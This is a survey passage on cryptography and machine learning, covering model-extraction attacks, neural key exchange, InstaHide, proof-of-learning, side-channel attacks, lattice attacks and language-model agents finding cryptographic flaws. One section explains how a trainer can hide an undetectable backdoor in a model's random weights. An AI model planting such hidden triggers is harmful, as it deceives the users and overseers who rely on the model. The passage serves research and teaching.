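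Smooth functions are common in transformers, the networks behind language models. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used 8,193 queries to recover the approximate directions of the hidden weights in one block of a small image transformer from the curvature of the block's output. But their attacker can send arbitrary numbers straight into the block and read its exact output, which a chatbot's users can't do.

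Low numerical precision is another obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that most of these attacks need 64-bit arithmetic and fairly small, simple networks. Many modern models compute with 16-bit numbers, which have only three or four significant digits, so small changes in slope are lost to rounding.

The attack that came closest to extracting a commercial language model was simpler. The last layer of such a model turns a hidden list of, for example, 2,048 numbers into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways, so an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the layer with linear algebra. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They recovered the last layer up to a change of coordinates, but no earlier layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces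 to make the attack harder.

### Defences against extraction

Rounding the answers is an obvious defence, but an attacker can get around it by taking a bigger step. If the network in the first example rounded its output to whole numbers, the answers for x = 3 and x = 3.01 would both be 7, and the slope would appear to be 0. But the answer for x = 13 would be 67, and (67 − 7)/10 gives the correct slope of 6. Hasan and Vassilev found the same for transformers. Rounding and added noise seemed to protect the model, but adjusting the step size restored most of the attack's accuracy.

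In 2025 Kurian and Aysu published TraintoDefend, the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It trains neurons to have similar weights, in the hope that they will switch at the same time and blur each other's signatures. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the attacks failed when the software grouped signatures that seemed to belong to the same neuron. The signatures themselves were still readable, because neurons with similar weights often switch at different points. But the software treated two signatures as equal if enough of their entries agreed, so it could merge (1, 2, 3, 4) with (1, 2, 3, 9). Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the entries at once. In six protected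 networks, the share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100%.

The defence exploited a shortcut in the attackers' software but did not stop the leak. A 48-hour test with existing tools couldn't reveal this, but an attacker who knew how the defence worked needed to change only one rule to get around it.

### Neural key exchange

Key exchange lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Most methods rely on the assumption that some problem, such as learning with errors (LWE), is hard to solve. In 2002 Ido Kanter, Wolfgang Kinzel and Eran Kanter proposed using neural networks that learn from each other instead.

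In a typical version, Alice and Bob each have a small network with three hidden neurons. Each neuron has 100 secret weights, which are whole numbers from −3 to 3. They repeat the following steps:

1. Both feed the same public random input into their networks. Each hidden neuron produces +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum.
2. Each of them announces the product of the three signs.
3. If the two products agree, both adjust the weights of the neurons whose sign matches the product.

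After a few hundred rounds, Alice's and Bob's networks have identical weights, which can serve as a key. There are 7^300 possible sets of weights, or about 2^842, far too many to try. An eavesdropper can train a third network on the same messages, but it learns much more slowly because Alice's and Bob's networks adjust to each other but not to the eavesdropper's.

The designers had shown that this eavesdropper usually fails, but they had no proof that every efficient one does, and no reduction from a problem others had tried to solve. The huge number of possible keys was no substitute for either, because a good attack doesn't try them one by one.

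Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Shamir broke the scheme in three ways the same year. In one attack, the eavesdropper corrects likely mistakes. Suppose the eavesdropper's three sums are 9, −1 and 5, so the product of the signs is −1, but Alice announces +1. At least one sign must be wrong, most likely the one whose sum is closest to zero. The eavesdropper flips that sign and updates the network as Alice would. Another attack simulates many networks, copies the successful ones and drops the rest. With a few thousand networks, which a computer can easily simulate, this attack found the key more than half the time.

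Kanter, Kinzel and colleagues replied that a wider range of weights would restore security. Alice and Bob would need more rounds, but the success rate of the known attacks would fall exponentially. In 2004 members of the same group found an attack that the wider range didn't stop. It uses many simulated eavesdroppers that cooperate by majority vote. Researchers still publish variants, but no major security standard uses the method.

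### InstaHide

In 2020, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed InstaHide, which was meant to let hospitals and other owners of private images train a shared model without revealing the images. It mixes each private image with several others, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel. The model trains on the mixtures and loses little accuracy. Huang and colleagues described this as encryption, with the random choices as a one-time key.

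For example, four images might have the values 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.6 at the same pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. InstaHide mixes them with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which gives 0.24, or −0.24 if the sign flips. An attacker who ignores the sign gets 0.24 either way, so the sign flip hides at most one bit per pixel. A one-time pad, which also uses each key only once, would make every pixel value equally likely.

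Huang and colleagues pointed to the hard problem of finding which few images in a large collection add up to a given mixture, but they didn't prove that an attacker has to solve it. They also had no precise definition of privacy, so it was unclear what such a proof should show.

InstaHide's designers did follow Kerckhoffs's principle, however, by publishing the method and a challenge of 5,000 mixtures made from 100 private images. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke the scheme within months. They discarded the pixels' signs and trained a neural network to recognise when two mixtures contain the same private image. Since each private image was in about 100 mixtures, they could then search for the image most consistent with all of them, and they recovered recognisable copies of the originals. The attack didn't require identifying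 the other images in a mixture, so the difficulty of that problem gave no protection.

Huang and colleagues replied that the attack takes much more computation on large data sets. It compares every pair of mixtures, about 12.5 million pairs in the challenge, and ten times as many mixtures would make about a hundred times as many pairs. Cryptographers would consider this weak protection, because they expect the attacker's work to grow exponentially while the user's hardly grows.

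Carlini and colleagues also proved that no scheme of this type can meet a stronger definition, modelled on the one for encryption. As with the confidentiality of training data, such a definition conflicts with usefulness, because an attacker can tell disguised cats from disguised dogs if a learner can.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, was meant to let someone prove that they had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between saves. To check the claim, a verifier repeats some of the training steps, starting with those that changed the weights most, and compares the results with the saved weights.

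Cryptographic proofs of training take far more computation, but they are sound no matter which method a cheating prover tries. Jia and colleagues instead listed several ways to fake a record and argued that each would take at least as much computation as honest training. They had no argument about other methods.

The weak point was the verifier's tolerance for small differences between the repeated steps and the saved weights, which it needs because graphics processors round differently. For example, a thief could steal a model with a single weight of 10 and face a verifier that accepts differences of up to 0.1. The thief writes a record in which the weight rises from 0 to 10 in 125 steps of 0.08, and attaches data chosen so that training on them hardly changes the weight. Each repeated step then ends about 0.08 from the next saved value, so the verifier accepts it.

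*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes attacks of this kind. The attacker invents the intermediate weights, then makes small changes to ordinary training data until each step appears to lead to the next. Attackers have long altered images in much the same way to fool classifiers. A fake record needs fewer steps than real training, so producing it can take less computation.

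Most of the scheme's designers then joined in attacking it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), they objected that the earlier attacks were hard to reproduce or worked only with weak verification settings, and presented new attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works, such as which weights a given number of steps can reach.

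## Using machine learning to attack ciphers

In 1991, Rivest could report little about learning algorithms helping codebreakers, and the theorems on unlearnable functions suggest why. Machine learning has had more success against easier targets, such as the physical signals that leak from a chip or a cipher with some of its rounds removed. In 2026, language model agents also began to find new mathematical attacks, which only a small group of human experts had done before.

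### Reading keys from power measurements

A chip uses slightly more power when more of its gates switch. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives the example of adding 127 and 64, which takes more energy than adding 64 and 64. An attacker with the device and an oscilloscope can record its power use while it encrypts. Cryptographers call such a recording a trace.

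Early in AES, the chip combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table. If a trace shows how many 1s the value from the table contains, an attacker who knows the message can compute this number for all 256 possible key bytes and rule out those that don't match. With exact readings, five messages usually leave only one candidate. The attacker can work on each of the 16 key bytes separately, which means testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates instead of 2^128.

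Readings are noisy, so the attacker first collects training data from an identical device. They set its key, record thousands of traces, and label each with the value the chip was processing. A classifier trained on these examples then predicts the values from the target's traces. The oldest attack of this kind, the template attack of 2002, modelled the measurements for each value as a Gaussian distribution. According to Cloudflare, researchers have used other machine learning methods since about 2010 and deep learning since 2016.

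This transfer came early because the task was already a classification problem. Attackers can record as many labelled examples as they have time for. The classifier only has to beat chance, because the evidence from many traces adds up, and anyone can check the resulting key by decrypting a message with it. Some chips insert random delays so that the same step happens at a different point in each trace. In 2017, Eleonora Cagli and colleagues got around this with convolutional networks, an image-recognition technique that can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs in a trace.

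Another common protection is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares, much as in multi-party computation. A secret bit of 0 becomes either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a secret bit of 1 becomes either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Suppose the power reading is 10 when the chip handles a 0 and 12 when it handles a 1. The reading for each share then averages 11 whatever the secret bit is. But the two readings are equal if the bit is 0 and different if it is 1, so an attacker who compares them still learns the bit. In older attacks, the attacker usually had to work out where in the trace the chip handles each share and how to combine the readings, but a neural network can learn both from examples.

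More shares make this harder. If the attacker can read each share correctly 90% of the time, the secret bit comes out right 82% of the time with two shares and only 63% of the time with six. The same build-up of errors protects parity with noise, and it also makes the network harder to train. In 2022 Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner attacked a version of the encryption scheme Kyber with up to six shares. (Kyber has since become the US standard ML-KEM.) They first trained a network on a version with fewer shares, then copied its weights into a larger network and continued training. The final network recovered a bit of the secret message with probability above 99%. At exactly 99%, all 256 bits would be right in only about 8% of attempts, so an attacker may have to repeat the measurement.

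The AI-assisted attack that news reports said had cracked Kyber requires physical access to the chip and relies on leaks from one implementation, so it doesn't affect the scheme's mathematics. Cloudflare also points out that finding a neural network that works on a new target can take weeks on a powerful cluster. It wanted attacks to become stronger and easier to use so that chip makers could measure how much their products leak. Later in 2023, Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google worked towards this with a single network design that needs no manual tuning. It broke four protected chip implementations of elliptic-curve signatures and, on a protected version of AES, did about as well as specialised attacks.

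### A network as a statistical test

Side-channel attacks learn about a device. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a network on nothing but the output of a cipher. The target was Speck32/64, a small cipher published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. Each round rotates, adds and XORs two 16-bit numbers. (XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.)

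Gohr started from differential cryptanalysis, which uses pairs of messages with a chosen difference. XORing both messages with the same key doesn't change their difference, because the key cancels out, but addition sometimes does. For example, the numbers 4 and 5 differ only in their last bit. Adding 2 to both gives 6 and 7, which also differ only in the last bit, but adding 1 gives 5 and 6, which differ in the last two. The difference therefore spreads a little more in each round. Gohr chose pairs that differ in a single bit, which the first rotation moves to the top of its 16-bit number. Any carry out of the top bit is discarded, so the first addition can't spread the difference.

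The network was trained on ten million pairs of encrypted messages. In half the pairs, the original messages had the chosen difference, and in the other half they were unrelated. The network had to classify each pair, which makes the task a security game with a trained adversary. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of a conventional test, which computes the probability of every possible difference between the two encrypted messages.

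| Rounds of Speck | Gohr's network | Conventional test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

An accuracy of 61.6% is enough to find a key. The attacker guesses the last round's key, undoes that round for many ciphertext pairs, and gives the results to the network. If the guess is right, the pairs look as if they had gone through one round fewer; otherwise they look more random. The network classifies real pairs as real 23 percentage points more often than random ones, so 100 independent pairs separate the two cases by more than four standard deviations. With further refinements, Gohr reduced the work needed to attack 11 rounds of Speck from about 2^46 encryptions to 2^38.

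The network beat a test that already used all the information in the difference, which was puzzling. Gohr XORed the same random number into both outputs of a pair, which leaves their difference unchanged. The network could tell the altered pairs from the originals, so it must have used the outputs themselves as well. In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues found that it relied on differences one and two rounds before the end. The outputs contain information about these differences because anyone can partly undo the last round of Speck without the key, since its final step only XORs two numbers that are both visible in the output. This reveals half of the cipher's internal state one round earlier and gives statistical hints about the rest. Benamira and colleagues then wrote a conventional test based on the same idea, which was about as accurate as the network and ran faster.

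Through the network, human cryptanalysts found information that they had overlooked, and once they understood it, they no longer needed the network. In 2022 Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended Gohr's type of attack to 13 rounds, mainly by improving the conventional parts around the network. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attack on Speck32/64 as a conventional one on 14 rounds, which takes about 2^61 operations and leaves eight rounds as a safety margin.

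### Training a network to find a lattice secret

Emily Wenger and colleagues introduced the SALSA attacks in 2022 to try to recover the secret in learning with errors (LWE). The attacker trains a transformer to predict the number b from the list a. If the transformer learns to do this even roughly, the attacker can query it to find the secret.

Suppose the secret is (1, 0, 1) and all arithmetic is modulo 17. For a = (4, 9, 6), b is 10, apart from the error. If we change the second entry from 9 to 14, b stays at 10, because the secret has a 0 there. If we instead change the first entry from 4 to 9, b rises to 15. The attacker makes such changes one position at a time and checks whether the trained network's output changes. In effect, the attacker trains a copy of the function on examples, then uses chosen queries to extract the secret from the copy.

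The first version recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, of which only three or four were 1 and the rest 0. Such secrets are very weak, because there are only 341,376 ways to place three 1s among 128 positions, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly. Later versions prepared the data with conventional lattice algorithms before training, and handled secrets with far more 1s. In 2024 Samuel Stevens and colleagues reached 1,024 entries, the smallest size that people use for homomorphic encryption. Some homomorphic encryption schemes use secrets that are mostly zeros, because bootstrapping then takes less computation.

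The preparation step adds and subtracts samples until the entries of a are small compared with q. This makes the errors larger but keeps the sum from wrapping around. If all entries lie between −q/20 and q/20 and the secret contains ten 1s, the sum always stays between −q/2 and q/2. The network then has to learn little more than an ordinary weighted sum. With the same entries and a typical secret from ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, the sum would wrap around about half the time. The proofs about cosine neurons in an earlier section suggest that training makes little progress on functions that wrap around often.

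Wenger and colleagues compared several attacks in a 2024 benchmark. They used Kyber's dimensions but gave the secret only 9 to 11 nonzero entries. SALSA and a related method called Cool and Cruel both recovered such secrets in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack found none in more than 1,100 hours. Real ML-KEM-512 secrets have about 350 nonzero entries out of 512, so these attacks don't threaten the standard.

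The comparison is also less favourable to machine learning than it looks. Cool and Cruel came out of the SALSA project, but it doesn't use a neural network. It guesses the few secret entries that the preparation step leaves hard and finds the others with simple statistics. In 2025 Alexander Karenin and colleagues showed that this approach amounts to a known lattice method, the dual attack. They also set new records for sparse secrets with conventional tools. As with Speck, the trained network led researchers to a useful structure in the problem, and conventional methods then exploited it at least as well.

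### Agents that do the cryptanalysis

In these attacks, people chose the method and the network did one step. A language model agent can read the design of a scheme, look for a weakness and write the attack itself. Fluri and colleagues built their benchmark of 191 tasks to measure how well agents do this. Each task is based on a real scheme, such as a block cipher, a hash function or a signature scheme. Most come from four of NIST's public competitions for new standards. Nobody planted the weaknesses, and experts missed some of them for years.

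A program called the game controller scores the attacks. It holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the security game allows. The agent reads the source code and documentation, chooses a game, such as recovering the key or forging a message, and submits a script that plays it. The benchmark runs the script again with fresh random choices and counts the attack only if the script wins. Security games for AI agents often fail because nobody can compute whether an output was harmful. In this benchmark, the definition of security is a program, so it can grade any attack, including one that no human has thought of.

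Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. The weakest of the five models tested, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of these, and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. When models failed, they had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before producing working code. Because the attacks are published, the models could have remembered them, so Fluri and colleagues checked the records of the successful runs. In many cases, the models had found a different attack or a variant of the published one, which suggests that they weren't relying on memory alone.

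The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Some of these successes exploited gaps in a scheme's specification that had led to weak code, as with LIMA and DAGS, but two findings concerned the designs themselves:

- SpoC encrypts messages on small devices and detects tampering. Mythos 5 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, independently found the same attack, which recovers the full 128-bit key from two queries.
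- KINDI is an encryption scheme with a published proof that it withstands attackers who can request decryptions. Mythos 5 found an attack that sends altered ciphertexts and learns from how the recipient reacts to them, which exposed an error in the proof.

As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw. NIST had selected neither scheme, and experts tend to stop studying a scheme once it leaves a competition. The KINDI case shows that an error in a published security proof can go unnoticed for years if few people have a reason to read the proof closely.

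The benchmark also includes weakened versions of the 142 schemes, for instance with fewer rounds, and models broke between 24 and 61 of these. The difficulty of such versions is hard to set because a single extra round can make a practical attack infeasible. The best attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^99 for seven. For less familiar schemes, Fluri and colleagues had a language model propose the weaker settings. This sometimes introduced new flaws, which the tested models exploited, so breaking a weakened version doesn't always provide much evidence about the original's security.

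### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two larger results by the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first is an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition and was in the third.

HAWK's security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, the problem of recognising a familiar lattice in disguise. For example, the vectors (9, 4) and (11, 5) generate the ordinary square grid. Suppose an attacker sees only their squared lengths, 97 and 146, and their dot product, 9 × 11 + 4 × 5 = 119. The attacker must find combinations of the two vectors that are perpendicular and have length 1. This is easy in two dimensions. The second vector minus the first has squared length 146 − 2 × 119 + 97 = 5. Subtracting four times this new vector from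 the first gives a vector with squared length 1. HAWK-512, a version intended for real use, uses a disguised grid with 1,024 dimensions, and the known methods take exponential time.

A square grid also has symmetries, such as the reflection that turns (x, y) into (x, −y). This reflection keeps every point on the x-axis in place, so someone who can find it in the disguised grid learns where the axis lies. The search then continues in a smaller grid. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from its construction and don't help. Earlier researchers had proved that any other symmetry would lead to an attack, but they didn't know whether finding one was feasible. Mythos found that one of these other symmetries appears as the shortest vector in a second lattice with half as many dimensions, which anyone can compute from the public key.

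For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge, the expected work needed to find the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Attacks on both versions remain impractical. But designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, and HAWK's main advantage was that it was small and fast. Its designers have since withdrawn it from the competition.

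The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was sound. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

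The cryptographer Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, notes that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, and Green thinks AI is especially suited to this kind of work. Two years of expert review had evidently left some combinations of known tools untried, and other schemes have received less attention than HAWK.

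### Seven rounds of AES

The second result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack on AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. Such an attack stores one list of values in a large table and looks for matches with a second list, like the search for a pseudorandom code's secret checks. For example, if someone encrypts a message twice under two different 8-bit keys, the attacker can encrypt it under all 256 possible first keys, decrypt the ciphertext under all 256 possible second keys, and compare the results. That takes 512 operations instead of 65,536.

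In the best previous attack of this type on seven-round AES, one stage required guessing an unknown value with 256 possibilities and looking up each guess in the table. Mythos found a "fingerprint" of the data that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. For example, if an unknown number has been added to every entry of the list (5, 9, 12), the entries are useless for a lookup, but the gaps between them are still 4 and 3. The real fingerprint, which Mythos named the Möbius Bridge, is more complicated and takes longer to compute. Anthropic estimates that, with further savings elsewhere, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

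The attack is still far from practical. It takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under the same key. At a billion billion per second, the operations would take about 20 years, but encrypting the messages would take more than a million, so a faster search hardly changes the total time. Cryptanalysts study such attacks to see how quickly the full cipher's safety margin is shrinking, and this one still covers only seven rounds.

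Mythos at first did not take the problem seriously and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher. A researcher told the system that the models needed "a good amount of prompting", and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to request new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, all telling it to stay with the problem and aim for a publishable result. The key idea came at the end of those three days. The attack was complete after a few more days and a total of about a billion tokens.

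### Checking what a model has found

Mythos found the attack on AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject along the way. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because, as Green explains, it comes with code that recovers the key of the small challenge version within a few hours. Anyone can run this code on a new key and see whether it works, without understanding the mathematics.

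Nobody can run 2^89 operations, so the attack on AES can only be checked by reasoning. A reader has to confirm that the fingerprint is the same for all 256 values, that false matches are rare enough, and that the operation count is complete. The count matters most for a claimed speedup of a few hundred times, because one overlooked step could cancel much of it. Green therefore doubts whether the gain would remain if someone worked out every detail. Proofs that a computer can check would help, but an expert would still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim the attack depends on.

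Some of Anthropic's later results avoid the problem because the attacks are fast enough to run. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations, but Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. It improved attacks on three other designs, including the old hash function SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten.

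Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes than against ciphers such as AES. Designers of ordinary ciphers can keep adding messy operations until no structure remains that an attacker could use. Public-key schemes need a clean mathematical structure, because the owner of the secret key has to be able to undo the encryption. Researchers have found only a few suitable structures, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attack exists.

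### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Four months later, an AI system found a new attack on one of those structures. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices that include results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices.

The structure saves space. Ordinary LWE with 512 unknowns needs a table of 512 × 512 = 262,144 random numbers. ML-KEM-512 builds its table from four square blocks, and the first row of each block determines the others. If the first row is (1, 2, 3, 4), the second is (−4, 1, 2, 3) and the third is (−3, −4, 1, 2). Each first row has 256 numbers, so 1,024 numbers are enough for the whole table. Cryptographers call lattices built this way module lattices and describe them by the block size n (256 here) and the rank k, the number of blocks along each side (2 here).

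The paper's title, which thezvi quotes in full in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes its algorithms for module lattices of small rank as "quasi-polynomial". A quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In an invented example, a conventional attack might take 2^(n/2) operations and a quasi-polynomial one 2^((log₂ n)^4).

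| Block size n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^4,096 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^524,288 | 2^160,000 |

At n = 256 the quasi-polynomial attack is far too slow to be practical. It becomes faster than the other attack only somewhere between the last two rows, where neither could ever run. The result is still important because cryptographers had assumed that the quantum security of these lattices grows almost exponentially with n, and for small ranks it does not.

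The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers who assessed the results, reached a similar view of the real algorithm. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), the group calls the computation it needs "galactic". Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, the matching standard for signatures. The best previously known attacks are also impractical but need far less computation.

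The standards are also protected by keeping n fixed, since the algorithm improves relative to older attacks as n grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which is 4 in the strongest version of ML-KEM. Homomorphic encryption is more exposed because schemes such as CKKS typically use a single block and a larger n, often 32,768 or 65,536. Anthropic found no practical threat to any widely deployed scheme, but designers who choose a larger n may get less additional quantum security than they expected. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), called for other mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup".

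Nobody can test the algorithm by running it, because no quantum computer of the required size exists. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites the security engineer Keegan Ryan, who says this makes such findings hard to verify. However, Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the release included the main claims in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The claim is also better suited to a formal proof than the speedup on AES, because a theorem about how the running time grows doesn't depend on whether one step takes three operations or thirty.

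### What the other papers add

The remaining three papers deal with how hard lattice problems are in general. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, some results in the release show how a solution to one lattice problem would help to solve another, and others refine the estimates of how well existing attacks work. Results that link problems in this way are reductions, as is Regev's theorem about LWE, and they let cryptographers rely on fewer separate assumptions. The refined estimates help designers choose key sizes, which depend on exactly how much computation the best attack requires.

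The review group concluded that these findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which have no repeating blocks. According to the group's summary of Anthropic's negative results, the models found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice schemes, and no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not. Because the same models did find the quantum algorithm, their failure here is some evidence, though not proof, that these schemes resist such attacks. The results on hard-to-learn neurons and mixtures of Gaussians in an earlier section use ordinary, unstructured LWE, so the new algorithm doesn't weaken them.

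IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They follow from OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. The attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, so they too have no practical effect so far. The review group expects researchers to improve the quantum algorithm soon. It matters for the standards whether an improvement can make use of small blocks and higher ranks, because reducing the computation needed only at enormous values of n would leave ML-KEM as secure as before.

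AI systems have also made discoveries beyond those in the lattice papers. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in the encryption now in use. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the warning concerned a different discovery, whose details remain secret.

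## How researchers, courses and institutions carry ideas across

At the annual Crypto conference in 2018, Goldwasser listed eight problems in machine learning that cryptographers could help solve. They had already started on two, keeping data and models private and protecting training from tampering. The table shows what has happened since with the other six, and lists tracing data and tracing models separately.

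| Problem in 2018 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fool a model | The best classifiers resist more attacks but still fail on about one small photograph in four |
| Tracing who trained on your data | Membership inference became a standard privacy test, but it works poorly on large language models |
| Tracing the use of a model | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark their models' output |
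| Fairness | Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability supplied exact definitions, and the Israeli health insurer Clalit used multicalibration to predict COVID-19 risk |
| The right randomness for training | Researchers proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers |
| Cryptographic functions suited to machine learning | Approximate encryption and faster proofs now handle models with billions of parameters, though slowly |
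| Learning algorithms suited to cryptography | Some systems replace activation functions with polynomials, but large services run ordinary models on trusted hardware |

Goldwasser's "holy grail" for defending against altered inputs was a model that an attacker could fool only by solving a cryptographically hard problem. In 2020 Sanjam Garg and colleagues constructed an artificial task with this property. Each input carries digitally signed information about its correct label, protected by an error-correcting code so that small changes can't erase it. An attacker would have to forge a signature to change the model's answer. The method doesn't help ordinary classifiers, because their inputs, such as photographs, don't come with signed labels.

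Goldwasser also conjectured that people can trace the use of their data unless the trainer used a privacy-preserving method. Differential privacy limits tracing by definition. But in 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that membership inference barely beat guessing on language models trained without such a method. Training had used most passages only about once, which leaves little to detect.

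The result on randomness comes from one construction in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. In that construction, the training method draws random vectors, computes the cosine of each vector's product with the input, and learns how to weight the cosines. An honest trainer draws Gaussian vectors, while a dishonest one draws them from thin layers like those in continuous LWE, placed so that each vector's product with a secret vector is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the secret vector to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, so a value of 0.81 becomes roughly −0.81 and the model's answer flips. If lattice problems are hard, a buyer who inspects all the vectors can't efficiently tell them from Gaussian ones.

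### People, courses and funding

Some researchers work in both fields. Dwork moved from cryptographic protocols to privacy and then to fairness. Brendan McMahan, who helped invent federated learning, co-wrote both the 2016 paper on private training and Google's paper on secure aggregation. Specialists from the two fields have also worked together. The CAPTCHA team included the machine learning researcher John Langford, and the cryptographer Ilya Mironov worked on the 2016 private training paper with Ian Goodfellow, who did early work on altered images.

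A mixed team doesn't guarantee success. InstaHide lacked a precise definition of privacy even though one of its designers, Sanjeev Arora, is a leading complexity theorist. These papers are all well known, so they are a poor sample for judging how much collaboration helps. Counts of joint papers, or of citations between the two fields' conferences, would be better evidence.

MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a course that began on 3 February 2026, is devoted to the exchange between the two fields. It has modules on watermarking, verification, robustness and alignment, and privacy and security. A final project counts for 45% of the grade, and writing up lectures for other readers counts for 20%. One suggested project is to plant backdoors on which participants in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, would test their detectors. The teaching assistant, Neekon Vafa, co-wrote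 the proof that continuous LWE is as hard as LWE.

Vaikuntanathan also took the subject to TCC, a conference on the theory of cryptography, in 2025. The aim, according to his project page, *Machine Learning and Cryptography*, is to draw "the contours of a new field" and find concrete problems for it. Efforts to carry ideas from AI into cryptography are newer. When Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July 2026, it also announced an academic workshop on what language models can contribute to security and cryptography research.

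Some funders name cryptography explicitly. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with about £15 million, lists "information theory and cryptography" among its research areas. The project asks for proofs about what AI systems can hide or reveal. Since 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA has also funded the development of chips that speed up homomorphic encryption.

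### How far does the recipe extend?

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan argue that designers of AI systems should prepare for the worst attacker, as cryptographers do, because these systems are attractive targets. Both also have a commercial interest in the subject through Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption.

Some alignment researchers already work in a similar style. In a 2021 report on getting models to reveal what they know, the Alignment Research Center had a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a case in which it would fail. The builder then had to repair or replace the method.

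Sceptics reply that deep learning lacks the theory that cryptography relies on. RSA relies on factoring being hard, but nobody can name a similarly well-tested problem that an attacker would have to solve to make a chatbot misbehave. However, many guarantees don't require a theory of how networks work. An undetectable watermark is equally undetectable on any model, and a proof of inference only has to show that the arithmetic was done correctly. The objection is stronger when security depends on how training behaves, which is where proof-of-learning failed.

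A proof that an algorithm is secure doesn't protect an organisation from an employee who leaks the key. Cryptographers accept this, but encryption still helps because a short key is easier to guard than a million medical records.

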